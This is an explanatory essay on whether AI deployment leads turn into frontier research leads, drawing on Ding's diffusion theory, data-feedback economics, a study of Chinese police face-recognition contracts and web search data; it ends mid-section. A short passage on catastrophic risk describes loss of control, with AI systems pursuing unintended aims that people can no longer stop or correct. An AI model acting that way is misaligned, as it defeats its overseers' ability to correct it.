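# Deployment leads and frontier research leads in AI competition

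## Two kinds of lead

Companies and governments compete both to build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems and to put AI into wide use. A company can do very well at one and poorly at the other, as Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, did for much of 2025 and 2026. In May 2025 it announced that a billion people a month used its chatbot, Meta AI. *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years* (The News in Data) counted 20 months from Meta AI's launch to a billion monthly users, about half as long as Google's Gemini took. But the models behind Meta AI were middling, and in January 2026 *Meta beats on Q4 revenue* (Goldman 2026) described Meta as racing to catch up after falling behind Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. In July, Fortune (2026) still placed Meta's newest model behind the flagships of Anthropic and OpenAI on one coding measure.

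Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was in the opposite position. Claude's phone app had about 9 million monthly users in August 2025, according to one estimate collected by The News in Data. Another estimate put Claude at 245 million in May 2026, after months of very fast growth, but that was still only a quarter of Meta's figure from a year earlier. Yet Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 came first in a new ranking that Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests models from all the main developers, published on 27 October 2026. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first among 74 models, with 65 points against a median of 40, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*.

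Meta had by then closed much of the gap. On 12 October it released a stronger model, which Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) presents as a frontier model, one at or near the limit of what any model can do. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called it "our first frontier model" (Veiga, *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*, 2026). Analysts at SemiAnalysis say a frontier model takes data, talent and compute (the chips, data centres and electricity that train models and run them for users). Meta's billion users could supply some of the data, and a rich company can buy the rest.

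### What counts as being ahead

A developer or country holds a *frontier research lead* when its models have more general capability than any rival's. General capability is what a model can do across many unrelated tasks, including tasks it was not built for. Testers estimate it with sets of tests. The Artificial Analysis index combines nine tests and gives equal weight to four areas: office work, coding, science, and general knowledge and reasoning. Claude Opus 5.5, the overall leader, came top on three of the nine, and five other models led the other six.

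Points on an index are a poor unit for measuring a lead because they depend on which tests the index includes. In October Artificial Analysis replaced several of its exams, which by the firm's count widened the gap between the leader and the best open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify) from 3 points to 12. The developer of that open-weight model had not yet released its parameters, and the best models that people could already download were 26 points behind. Analysts therefore usually state a lead in months. The *capability gap* is the time between a leading model's release and the day a rival's model reaches the same measured level. If a leader scores 60 in January and a rival first scores 60 in July, the gap is six months, whatever the leader has scored since. A lead in months also depends on the choice of tests, though to a lesser degree.

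A *deployment lead* means having AI in wider or deeper use than rivals, measured by users, share of firms, installed systems or contracts. These measures can be hard to interpret. Doubao, the chatbot of the Chinese company ByteDance, had 529 million monthly users in July 2026 according to 杜 and 罗 (2026) in *AI App月报*, a monthly survey of Chinese AI apps. A competing count by QuestMobile, published on 4 August in 凤凰网's *QuestMobile发布AI原生APP用户规模榜* (2026), gave it 382 million. User counts also don't measure depth, since someone who glances at an AI summary and an engineer who hands over a day's work each count as one user. When Meta announced a billion monthly users for its chatbot, it was unclear how many had sought it out and how many had merely come across it inside an app, as eNCA noted in *Meta AI bot used a billion times monthly*.

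For countries, the matching idea is *diffusion*, the spread of a technology through an economy, an army or a population after its invention. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) describes the American and Chinese strategies as opposite bets. The United States, which remains ahead at the frontier, is betting that the best models will bring lasting strategic advantage, while China mainly emphasizes rapid adoption, cheap models that are good enough, and exports. Just Security's *Shaping the World's AI Future* (2025) argues that being first to a breakthrough often fails to bring lasting market leadership, and that wide adoption matters more. That argument concerns who profits and whose standards spread, and a country could lead in both without ever building the best model.

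An *application-domain lead* is a deployment lead, or better systems, in one field such as face recognition, coding or driving. Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi chatbot, shows that a company can lead in one field while trailing overall. In July 2026 its K3 model topped a public ranking for front-end development (building the part of a website that visitors see), above the Claude and GPT models of the time, according to 杜 and 罗. In October its successor, K3.1 Pro, had the best score on one of the coding tests in the Artificial Analysis index but was 12 points behind on the index as a whole.

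Much of the argument about AI competition confuses these two kinds of lead. A company may have the best face recognition in the world because it had a hundred million photographs, but that isn't evidence that it can write software or design a drug. Coding is a less clear case, since programming skill is useful in many other tasks, including AI research.

### Where a deployment advantage comes from

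Access to data, scale of use and state procurement can each put a developer ahead in deployment, and they bring different benefits.

Access to data gives a developer training material that rivals cannot get, such as hospital records, factory sensor logs or street footage. A developer does not need many users to have this access, because it can buy an archive or may already own one from an older line of business.

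Having many users brings a company revenue, an ongoing record of what they ask for and where the system fails them, and experience in keeping a service cheap and reliable for millions of people.

State procurement, meaning government buying of AI systems, can give a company money, protected demand (a customer who will not quickly switch to a slightly better rival) and access to government data that no private buyer holds. A police contract for face recognition might supply all three, including footage from thousands of cameras. If the company's software then improves, the contract alone does not show which of the three caused the improvement.

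### How a language model is made

Whether any of this affects general capability depends on where it can be used in building a model. ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, which take in text and return a probability for every possible next *token*, a word or a piece of one. These probabilities depend on the model's parameters, a huge set of numbers that training adjusts.

Training begins with pretraining. The developer gathers an enormous amount of text, mostly web pages, books and computer code, and has the model predict each token from the ones before it. Each prediction incurs a penalty of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. A probability of 0.9 gives a penalty of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. The training program then shifts all the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the average penalty, and repeats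 this over trillions of tokens. Predicting chemistry papers and code well requires a fair amount of chemistry and programming, so general capability starts to appear at this stage, although no one has given the model a particular task.

A pretrained model continues text. It does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions, so developers train it further with human feedback. People write good answers for the model to imitate. They also compare pairs of answers and mark the better one, and the developer uses those choices to train a separate *reward model*, which gives each answer a score *r*. The scores are fitted so that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). Equal scores mean even odds, and if A scores one point higher, about 73 people in 100 would choose it.

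*Reinforcement learning* then uses those scores, with a program that scores the model's attempts and strengthens the behaviour that scored better. If a task has a checkable result, such as a sum or software that must pass tests, a computer can score millions of attempts without human judges.

Developers can use data from users at each of these stages. They can add conversations to the pretraining text. A thumbs-up, a choice between two drafts, or an annoyed second attempt at the same question is evidence of which answer was better, and can help train a reward model. Developers can also turn real requests into practice tasks for reinforcement learning, particularly in coding, where they can see whether the user kept the code and whether it ran.

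Users can also influence a model without adding to its training data, by showing the developer what to fix. ByteDance says it kept bringing in feedback from users and developers while it built its Seed 2.1 models, and checked its direction against real cases (杨, 2026, *字节豆包Seed2.1 正式发布*). This description fits equally well whether ByteDance trained on the feedback or used it to set priorities, and the two uses could have very different effects on general capability.

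### How use could raise capability, and how it could cost a lead

*Feedback from use* is any way in which deploying AI makes its developer's later models more capable. It could work by four routes:

- Data from users can enter training at any of the stages just described.
- Customers and governments pay, and their money buys compute for bigger training runs and more experiments.
- Engineers who keep a system running for millions of people acquire practical know-how, which they can apply to the next model.
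- AI that a company has built as a product can do part of that company's own AI research.

Of these routes, only the data and the know-how depend closely on having many users. Revenue from any source can buy chips, and Meta can pay for them from advertising even if nobody uses its chatbot. AI-assisted research hardly needs outside customers. Zuckerberg predicted in January 2025 that the first company to build a highly skilled AI engineer would have "a meaningful advantage in deploying it to advance their AI research", in remarks that the investment firm BOND reproduced. He was describing deployment to the company's own staff, which a laboratory with few customers can also do.

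Serving users can also slow a developer's frontier research, because it takes up chips that could be training the next model. Moonshot ran short of compute in July 2026. After the release of K3, the Kimi app's monthly users rose by 62%, to about 42 million, and on 19 July the company stopped taking new consumer subscriptions to keep compute for existing subscribers, 杜 and 罗 reported.

Deployment also makes a model easier to imitate. In *distillation*, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, which can copy part of its ability. A rival can do this by sending a deployed model many questions and training on the answers. Developers can try to detect this and block the accounts, but they cannot keep answers secret while selling them to the public. A laboratory that holds its best model back for internal use avoids the problem but gives up the revenue. If a developer releases a model's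 weights openly, rivals can copy the whole model.

So wide use could strengthen a developer's later models or hold them back, and reasoning alone is not enough to tell which effect is larger. Whether a deployment lead produces a frontier research lead is therefore one of the subject's two main questions.

### The harms at stake

The other question is which lead matters more for *catastrophic risk*, the chance of harm on the scale of mass death or of lasting loss of human control over AI. The term covers four different harms.

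Loss of control means that AI systems pursue aims their developers never intended and people can no longer stop or correct them. The danger plausibly grows with general capability, because a weak system is easier to catch and shut down. It may also grow with deployment, since a system that already runs factories, bank transfers and power grids has more ways to act on the world.

Misuse means that criminals, terrorists or other attackers use AI to do damage they could not have done without it, for instance by making a biological weapon or disabling a hospital network. It requires a capable model and an attacker with access to it. Deployment gives attackers that access, and releasing the weights openly makes it permanent, because nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded.

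AI could make war more likely as well as more deadly. Armies may hand decisions to systems that act faster than commanders can follow. A state that sees a rival about to pull far ahead may also attack while it still can, so a lead can be dangerous even if nobody ever uses the AI as a weapon.

Concentration of power means that a small group, whether a company, a government or a faction inside one, uses AI to dominate everyone else. The extreme case is a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. This harm fits the definition of catastrophic risk least well, because it could happen without killing anyone and some humans would still control the AI. But the rest of humanity would have lost control of the AI, possibly for good.

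One capability can contribute to several of these harms. Anthropic's Mythos model found software flaws that the best human experts had missed, and JPMorganChase warned that such an ability could expose civilian systems such as banks, power networks and hospitals to hostile states and non-state attackers. Whether the result is war, crime or better-defended software depends partly on who has the model and how long they are the only ones who have it.

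The answer to the question about risk may therefore differ from harm to harm. It also depends on how much wide use adds to general capability. If it adds little, a government worried about a decisive strategic advantage can concentrate on the few laboratories at the frontier. If it adds a great deal, that government also has to watch the companies with the most users and the largest state contracts, including those whose current models are mediocre.

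## What economic theory and history predict

The best-known case for the importance of deployment is Jeffrey Ding's *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that countries become great powers by spreading certain technologies through their whole economies, and that being first to a breakthrough matters much less. He told Kuo (2025), in *Is China Gaining Ground in Technology Diffusion?*, that leadership depends less on how brilliant a country's Silicon Valley is than on how well knowledge travels from there to places like Iowa City.

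Ding writes about national wealth and power. He does not ask whether wide use of AI produces better models, but his history is relevant to that question.

### Why spreading a technology can beat inventing it

The theory covers only *general-purpose technologies*, such as the steam engine, electricity and the computer. Ding lists three features of these technologies in *China's AI Implementation Gap*: they keep improving for a long time, they are useful in many industries, and most of the gain arrives only after those industries have made changes of their own.

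Factory electrification shows why the gain comes late. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine drove all the machines through shafts and belts. Owners at first replaced the steam engine with an electric motor, kept the belts, and gained little. Productivity rose once they powered each machine separately and rearranged the factory to suit the work. In a South China Morning Post interview excerpted in Climateer Investing's *China vs. USA* (2026), Ding put the delay in the United States at four decades after the first dynamo.

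Ding does not count electric vehicles as a general-purpose technology because they have one main use, transport. AI will probably transform electric car manufacturing, while better electric cars do little for AI. So on his theory, leading the world in one application does not give a country the kind of lead that changes the ranking of great powers.

Ding argues against the *leading-sector* theory, which holds that a country rises by dominating innovation in the newest fast-growing industry and collecting something like monopoly profits from it. He argues that nobody can keep a general-purpose technology to themselves for long, because too many firms and universities in too many countries work on it. By one estimate he cites, 93 percent of the growth in rich countries' total factor productivity (output growth that extra workers and machines do not explain) comes from knowledge from abroad.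 If every advanced economy eventually gets the invention, the difference between them is how many of their firms can use it. Ding thinks this depends mostly on the supply of ordinary engineers.

### The United States and Germany, 1870 to 1914

In 1870 Britain was still the leading industrial economy. By 1914 the United States had passed it in productivity but Germany had not, although Germany's strength in science had made it seem the more likely of the two to do so. German firms and universities led the world in chemistry, and the best American chemistry students went to Germany for their doctorates, as Ding points out in The New Bazaar's *AI and the Global Battle for Tech Supremacy* (2024).

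The American advantage was in machine tools, which cut and shape metal. A traditional gunmaker filed each part by hand until it fitted its neighbours. A worker with a milling machine and fixed gauges could make thousands of parts so alike that any of them would fit any gun. Makers of sewing machines adopted the method, followed by makers of bicycles and then cars. The economic historian Nathan Rosenberg, whose work Ding draws on, argued that it spread so easily because all these industries had to cut metal accurately. A toolmaker who solved a problem for a sewing-machine company could therefore sell the solution to a bicycle company.

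Factories also needed people who could set up and maintain the machines. The United States trained a wider base of mechanical engineers than its rivals did, and the profession turned good practice into standards and textbooks that an average engineer could follow. Machine tools and interchangeable parts spread to almost every branch of American industry, and the economy grew faster than Britain's or Germany's. Even in chemistry, where Germans made the famous discoveries, American firms did well by using basic processes across many industries.

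Toolmakers built better tools because they had many customers with different problems, which is a real case of feedback from use. But the improvement stayed in machine tools, and their wide use did not make the United States the leader in chemistry. The country did become the world's leading scientific power by the middle of the twentieth century. The wealth from its factories presumably helped, but so did refugees from Europe and wartime government money. If that counts as a deployment lead turning into a research lead, it took about half a century.

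It is hard to say how far the case supports Ding's theory, because the United States also had more people, more natural resources and a larger home market than Germany. David Kang raises a similar objection in *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a set of reviews with a reply from Ding. Kang disputes Ding's chapter on Japan, which led in consumer electronics in the 1980s but never overtook the United States. Ding says Japan failed because computers did not spread widely enough through its economy, particularly its service industries. Kang thinks Japan had too few people to catch up, and gives even more weight to a complacent, inward-looking culture that put off economic reforms. On population, Ding replies that the challenge was serious, because in the early 1990s Japan's output per person reached about 85 percent of the American level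 and its total output 71 percent. That is reasonable evidence that Japan was a real contender, but it doesn't show that slow diffusion stopped it.

Other reviewers in the set worry that the theory is too easy to fit to events after the fact. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen ask Ding to say in advance which institutions spread technology well, instead of inferring it from who succeeded. Daniel Drezner doubts that anyone can recognise a general-purpose technology early enough to act on it. Ding concedes that the institutions have varied, from night lectures for mechanics in industrial Britain to computer science degrees. He is more confident about early recognition, citing methods that count how many fields take up an invention. Machine learning patents are already cited across a much wider range of fields than biotechnology patents. He also limits what he claims to explain, telling ECIPE (2025)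 that the book takes it as given that technology drove Britain's rise and asks how it did so.

### The Soviet Union, China and the index

The Soviet Union was strong in research but weak at spreading it through the economy, the reverse of the United States in 1900. By 1970 it spent a larger share of its national product on research and development than any other country, and it had launched the first satellite. But Soviet planners set production targets, and smaller firms had little reason to adopt new technology, so most of the research never reached the wider economy. Ding (2024), in *The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power*, argues that Western observers overrated Soviet strength because they judged it by research spending, and that they are now making the same mistake about China.

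Ding's main evidence is a reworking of the Global Innovation Index, in which the World Intellectual Property Organization, a United Nations agency, ranks countries on many indicators. In *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, testimony to the US Senate's intelligence committee, Ding (2023) sorted indicators from the 2020 edition into two groups, innovation and diffusion. The innovation group included the quality of a country's top three universities and the research spending of its top three firms. The diffusion group included links between universities and businesses. He then averaged each country's world rank within each group, so a lower number is better.

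| | Average rank, innovation | Average rank, diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| China | 13.8 | 47.2 |
| United States | 11.9 | 26.9 |

The two countries are about two places apart on innovation and twenty apart on diffusion. These gaps are suggestive, but they don't measure how far AI has spread. Ding decided which indicators went into which group, and many of the diffusion indicators are conditions that should help technology spread, such as those university links. He also offers more direct evidence. Most AI applications need cloud computing, and in 2018 over 85 percent of American firms used it, more than double the Chinese rate. All of these figures predate ChatGPT.

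RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025) presents Ding's argument that the United States is training for a sprint to artificial general intelligence when it should prepare for a "diffusion marathon" lasting decades. Ding still held this view in June 2026, when he told UBS that it would be very surprising if China came out ahead and that the United States has "a much larger margin to fail". He worries more about American policy, above all limits on foreign students and cuts to universities, because the United States beat Japan in computing partly by recruiting software engineers from around the world.

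People who share Ding's premise can still disagree about who is winning. The Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (2026) also argues that power comes from deploying AI at scale, and concludes that China may already be years ahead because it has put AI into factories, ports, power grids and hospitals. Ding thinks such successes in selected fields hide slow adoption elsewhere. He also distrusts surveys in which 90 percent of firms report using AI, because "using AI" can mean almost anything.

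Part of China's record does not fit well with the idea that a research lead requires a deployment lead. In 2023 Ding and two co-authors wrote that China was "years, not months" behind in language models. By 2026 he was describing Chinese firms as exceptional and at the frontier, while still finding that AI and cloud computing had spread poorly through Chinese business. If he is right on both counts, Chinese laboratories caught up without broad business adoption. They had other help, including large consumer apps at home and the published research of their American rivals, so this is weak evidence about how much any single factor contributed.

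### Where the argument stops

Ding told the senators that his argument concerns economic growth. He accepts that invention may deserve priority for other goals, such as prestige, control of supply chains and military power. Weapons might differ because a country can use them without spreading the underlying technology through its economy. The United States had only a few atomic bombs in 1945 and used two of them. But Ding points out that even in war, an army can be the first to field an advanced system and then fail to adopt it throughout its units.

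For catastrophic risk, this exception could matter more than the rule. People worried about a new pathogen or a decisive strategic advantage want to know who will get a dangerous capability first and how long they alone will have it, and forty years of slow adoption in small businesses provides little evidence about either.

### When customers make the product better

Ding writes about countries over decades. Companies make a narrower bet that serving customers this year will make next year's product better than a rival's. In *Data-enabled learning, network effects, and competitive advantage* (2023), the economists Andrei Hagiu and Julian Wright work out when that bet succeeds.

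In one economic model, two firms sell competing products. Each product has some value without customer data and becomes more valuable as the firm serves more customers, so every sale brings in both money and data. A firm that looks ahead will cut its price, even at a loss, to win customers it can learn from. Customers therefore get some of the benefit early, through low prices.

Hagiu and Wright separate learning across users from learning within one user's history. If thousands of people correct the same mistranslated idiom, the firm can fix it for everyone, whereas an app that remembers one customer's preference for British spelling helps only that customer. Learning across users makes a product better as more people use it, which economists call a network effect, while learning within one user's history makes switching to a rival inconvenient. Both help a company keep its users, but only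 learning across users can improve a model's general capability, because a model does not get better at chemistry by remembering a million people's preferences.

More users do not always mean a better product. An earlier article by Hagiu and Wright, *When Data Creates Competitive Advantage* (2020), lists conditions under which data gives a company an advantage. The data must add a lot to what the product could do anyway, rivals must be unable to buy similar data or copy the resulting improvements, and the value of extra data must not fall away too soon. Smart thermostats are the article's example of failing the last condition. They need only a few days to learn when a household likes to be warm, and several manufacturers sell equally good ones. Extra data stays useful for longer in driver-assistance systems, since rare and dangerous situations keep turning up after millions of miles.

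A data lead can also be easier to overcome when the data goes stale quickly. If only the last few months of data are useful, a newcomer doesn't have to match an incumbent's ten years of records.

An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, is sceptical that AI meets these conditions. It argues that AI products have few of the network effects that would keep a first mover dominant, and that competitors quickly copy, distil and reverse-engineer what a leader knows. If so, AI often fails the condition about copying.

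### When the advantage feeds itself

Better products attract users, users supply data, and data makes the product better. Whether this loop produces a lead that keeps growing depends on how strong each effect is.

Suppose a product's error rate is proportional to the amount of data raised to the power −0.3, so that 10 percent more data cuts errors by about 3 percent. Suppose also that each 1 percent cut in errors attracts 1 percent more users, and that data grows in proportion to users. A firm that happens to gain 10 percent more users will gain another 3 percent because its product improved, then another 0.9 percent, and so on, for a total of about 14 percent. The feedback adds less than half of the original gain before leveling off.

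The process can run away only if each round is at least as big as the one before. With an exponent of 0.3, a 1 percent cut in errors would have to increase the number of users by more than 3.3 percent. That could happen where two products are nearly identical and switching takes no money or effort. It is less likely where people choose a chatbot because it came with their phone or their employer pays for it.

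### When it runs out

The exponent of 0.3 is realistic for language models. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) fitted a curve to the prediction penalties of more than 400 models trained for the study. The part that depended on data fell as the amount of data grew, with an exponent of about 0.28. The curve also had a constant term, which neither more data nor a bigger model would remove.

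Such a floor makes a large difference. Suppose a product makes 10 errors in every 100 answers, and more data of the same sort could eventually remove 8 of them but not the other 2. Each tenfold increase in data halves the removable part, because 10 to the power minus 0.3 is about one half.

| Data | Errors that more data can remove | Errors that remain | Total per 100 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 8.0 | 2.0 | 10.0 |
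| 10× | 4.0 | 2.0 | 6.0 |
| 100× | 2.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 1,000× | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| 10,000× | 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 |

Early on, a company with ten times its rival's data makes 6 errors where the rival makes 10, and customers will notice. Later, the same tenfold lead means 2.5 errors against 3, and many customers won't notice. The circle also weakens as data accumulates. At the top of the table, a 1 percent cut in errors would have to bring in about 4 percent more users for growth to sustain itself. At a thousand times the data, it would have to bring in about 10 percent more, because more data can't remove most of the remaining errors.

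A small gap can still matter a lot. If each error is a car crash, a driving company has good reason to keep collecting data to remove half an error per hundred. A product can also keep improving after its curve flattens, because the error floor depends on the kind of data and the method, and a developer can lower it by changing either one.

A lead in one product differs most clearly from a lead in general capability when users can't judge the model's answers. Users supply plenty of evidence about errors they can recognise. Someone who asks a model to reword an email can tell whether the result is good, but someone who asks for a proof they could not have written often can't tell whether it is right, so their satisfaction says little about its correctness. A chatbot company could therefore make far fewer errors on emails while the lowest error rate it can reach in mathematics hardly changes.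 Software is more promising for the company because code runs or fails regardless of what the user thinks of it.

### Whether AI fits the pattern

The economic theory of general-purpose technologies has always included a link from use back to invention. Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg's *General purpose technologies 'Engines of growth'?* (1995), which Ding's definition draws on, describes this link as a problem of incentives. When a bank finds a new use for computers, building better computers becomes more profitable, and those better computers give other industries more reason to look for their own uses. Wide adoption therefore speeds up research on the technology. But suppliers anywhere can profit from the new demand if they can meet it, so it advances the whole frontier without determining who leads.

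AI might strengthen this link in a way that steam and electricity never did, because AI can do research on AI. Computers came closer, since engineers have long used software to lay out chips, but people still supplied the ideas. If AI systems can supply ideas too, research becomes one of the uses of AI, and the company that uses its AI best may also improve it fastest.

Ding raised this objection himself in a December 2024 interview with The New Bazaar and called it reasonable. He still expects AI to take decades to significantly affect the economy, because people will have to supervise the systems and organisations will have to restructure around them, as the factories did. He describes his approach as an outside view based on how competition over similar technologies has gone before, whereas people in the frontier laboratories reason from what they see AI doing now. He doesn't think either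 side is definitely wrong.

His reply is good on the economy but weaker on research, because an AI laboratory does not need a small manufacturer in Iowa to change anything. Laboratories already use their own models for much of their programming. In their review, Wei and Solingen raise the related possibility that AI may be unlike earlier technologies because its self-replication could drive its spread.

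How much automation would speed up research depends on what it leaves undone. If AI did half of the work on a research project instantly, and people did the rest at their old pace, the project would take half as long. If AI did 90 percent, the project would take a tenth of the original time, and at 99 percent, a hundredth. Automating the last few percent would therefore speed up research more than automating everything before it. That remaining work might include choosing which questions to pursue, or waiting for an experiment to finish on a limited supply of chips.

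In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan take a position between these views. They expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly and take automated AI research seriously, without assuming that it leads to superintelligence. Still, they expect human and organisational change to determine how quickly AI affects the world. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable results and on open-ended ones.

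That gap affects how much automation can speed up AI research. Much of this research is checkable, because researchers can measure whether a program runs faster or a model's prediction loss falls. Deciding what is worth trying is more open-ended. If these decisions make up a tenth of the work and humans keep making them, research can speed up at most tenfold. That would still be an extraordinary change, and slow adoption of AI in hospitals and government offices would not prevent it.

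So Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan could be right that institutions adopt AI slowly even if a few laboratories pulled rapidly ahead in research. Slow adoption would limit the economic gains, as Ding expects, but it would slow frontier research only if laboratories needed something from outside customers that they couldn't get elsewhere. The obvious candidate is money for chips. The other is data, and the theory suggests that customer data helps a lot at first, helps less as more accumulates, and helps mostly with the tasks customers bring.

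## Natural experiments on government contracts and user data

Economic theory doesn't settle how much a company gains from extra data. The cleanest test would be to give extra data to companies chosen at random. Economists can rarely do this, so they look for *natural experiments*, in which outside circumstances gave some firms more data than similar firms. One of the best-known natural experiments involves the Chinese police.

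### Police cameras and face-recognition firms

A face-recognition program learns from many pictures of the same faces taken from different angles, and the Chinese police have far more of these than any private company. When a city's police hire a firm to analyse street-camera footage, the firm gets access to it. One 2018 contract in Heilongjiang province called for a system that could store and analyse at least 30 million facial images. In *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022) asked whether firms with such contracts went on to make more products for commercial customers, such as shops.

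A police contract could either increase or reduce a firm's commercial output. The firm can reuse police footage, or a program trained on it, in a product for shops, but engineers working on the police system have less time to build commercial products.

The researchers compared police contracts with each other, rather than firms that had contracts with firms that had none, because a contract brings money, reputation and political connections as well as data. The study calls a contract data-rich if the Chinese prefecture awarding it (usually a city and its surroundings) had bought more high-resolution cameras per resident than the median prefecture at the time, and data-scarce if it had bought fewer.

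The researchers identified 7,837 Chinese face-recognition firms and matched them to a database of about three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019. They took the first police contract each firm won, which was data-rich for 387 firms and data-scarce for 532. Chinese firms must register new software with the government, so the researchers could count each firm's products in every half-year. They trained a program to sort the products by intended customer.

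Economists call the study's method *triple differences* because it involves three subtractions:

- Subtracting a firm's output before its contract from its output afterwards removes anything permanent about the firm, such as a talented founder.
- Subtracting the change over the same months at firms that won their contracts at other times removes anything that lifted the whole industry, such as a national subsidy.
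- Subtracting the gain after a data-scarce contract from the gain after a data-rich one removes whatever any police contract brings.

If the two groups of firms would otherwise have grown alike, what remains is the effect of the extra footage. Three years after the first contract, firms had released this many more products than just before it:

| Intended customer | After a data-scarce contract | After a data-rich contract | Difference |
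|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial | 5.8 | 7.7 | 1.9 |
| Government | 5.6 | 8.5 | 2.9 |

The 1.9 extra commercial products equal 20.2 percent of what the firms had released before their contracts, and the article reports a 51.9 percent increase in government products. So the footage helped firms sell to customers other than the police, but the extra footage accounts for only about a quarter of the commercial increase at the data-rich firms. The rest came from other benefits of a police contract, or from growth that would have happened anyway.

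The estimate of 1.9 is fairly uncertain, with a margin of error running from about 0.8 to 2.9. The gap was about one product after a year, narrowed to half a product after eighteen months, and then widened. In the two years before the contract, the groups differed by at most 0.6 of a product, which is within the margin of error, so the data-rich firms had no detectable head start and their output was not already growing faster.

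### How well the comparison holds up

Firms that won data-rich contracts were older and better funded, and they had already released more software (27 products on average, against 21). Comparing each firm before and after its contract removes the effect of a fixed advantage, but not of one that grows over time. Beraja and colleagues accounted for this using each firm's age, funding and past output, and the estimate barely changed. It also changed little when they controlled for the contract's size, the tasks it required and the prefecture's wealth, or when they left out Beijing and Shanghai.

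They also tested whether data-rich contracts helped firms only by making them look good to customers and investors. They looked only at subsidiaries whose parent company had already won a government contract through another subsidiary. One more contract should reveal little about such a company's quality, but the data-rich contracts still had a significant effect.

These checks are good, but police forces did not award contracts at random. A force that buys many cameras may also be a more demanding customer, which can teach a firm a lot. Controlling for the wording of the contract only partly deals with that. The researchers also used the number of cameras to infer how much footage a firm received, without seeing what the police shared.

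The study partly explains how the footage helped. Firms with data-rich contracts also released more software for storing and moving data, so they seem to have learned to handle large datasets. But controlling for this learning barely changed the main estimate. The researchers conclude that firms mostly reused the footage itself, or programs trained on it. For example, a program that follows a suspect from one street camera to the next can also follow a shopper through a store.

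The study's main limitation is that it counts new releases, such as software for shops, without measuring whether they recognise faces more accurately than earlier versions. The researchers partly address this by showing that the result holds for major new versions alone, and for video software, which is harder to make. They also point out that firms with more releases have higher market values. All the firms they studied worked on face recognition. The result is good evidence that government data helps a company within the field the data comes from, but it gives no evidence about general capability.

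The study also compares Chinese firms only with each other. Beraja and colleagues suggest that government data contributed to China's rise to global leadership in face recognition. This is plausible, but showing it directly would require comparing Chinese firms with foreign ones.

### The same firms in the age of language models

If police data had given SenseTime, Megvii and Yitu a general lead, it should have helped them when language models took off after 2022. They also had engineers, a record of selling AI to the state, and years of practice with deep learning, which underlies both face recognition and chatbots. SenseTime has since moved into language models, which it sells under the name SenseNova.

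But other companies took the top places. In February 2026 Zhipu, which grew out of Tsinghua University in Beijing, released GLM-5. It overtook a weeks-old model from Moonshot to rank first among open models on the Artificial Analysis index, according to The Star's *ByteDance, Zhipu jolt China’s AI model race ahead of New Year* (2026). By the summer Zhipu, now also called Z.ai, had topped some global rankings with GLM-5.2, and DeepSeek's V4 performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on many tasks, according to ETO's *Chinese AI undercuts American models* (2026), a digest of Chinese-language technology news. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, and none of these Chinese companies started in face recognition.

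This is weak evidence, since it concerns only a few companies and the face-recognition firms faced other obstacles. The United States put SenseTime, Megvii and Yitu on its trade blacklist in October 2019, which made it harder for them to buy American technology. The blacklist can't be the whole explanation, because Zhipu released GLM-5 a year after it was blacklisted in January 2025. A simpler explanation is that street video contains a lot of information about faces but very little about chemistry, law or programming.

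### Who wins tenders for language models

Chinese public bodies began buying language models in quantity in 2024. Jiang (2024), in *China's public sector accelerates AI adoption in 2024*, reported that 81 public tenders involving language models were awarded in the first half of that year, up from one a year earlier, and that Zhipu and iFlytek, a speech-recognition company, won the most.

Zhipu won government work in 2024 and had the top open model in 2026, but this is weak evidence that a deployment lead turned into a research lead. iFlytek won the same kind of work without reaching that position, and Moonshot and DeepSeek built models as good or nearly as good without being the main winners of government contracts. Public bodies may also have chosen Zhipu because its models were already strong, in which case its research led to the contracts. A proper test would be something like the camera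 comparison, with similar developers that differ only in the contracts they received, but there are too few developers for that.

Government contracts for language models probably also bring in less data than police contracts did. A face-recognition firm gets a large archive to work on, while a language-model company often installs its model on the customer's own machines, so the officials' questions and documents need never reach the company. The Standard's *OpenAI says China's Zhipu AI gaining ground amid Beijing's global AI push* describes Zhipu offering foreign governments their own language models and private hardware. Such arrangements may help the company by bringing in money and a reference for the next customer, but they give it little data to train on.

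Open-weight models separate deployment leads from research leads even further, because a company can win a contract to deploy a model it did not build. Some of the largest Chinese military contracts for installing DeepSeek's models went to 100 Trust, a private company from Taiyuan. DeepSeek gives its models away, so it may receive neither the fee nor the data from such a contract.

A company can also lead China's open-weight developers without leading the field. MERICS, a German research institute that studies China, notes that Chinese models dominate the open-weight rankings partly because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which make the best models, keep theirs closed.

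### What Google's clicks would do for Bing

People have argued about the value of user data for longer in web search than in AI. Google handles about 90 percent of the world's searches, and a US court ruled in 2024 that it was an illegal monopolist. One proposed remedy would force Google to share its records of what people search for and click on. *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2026) estimates what Microsoft's Bing would gain from those records. It examines the two halves of the feedback loop separately: how much a search engine improves with more data, and how much a better search engine attracts users.

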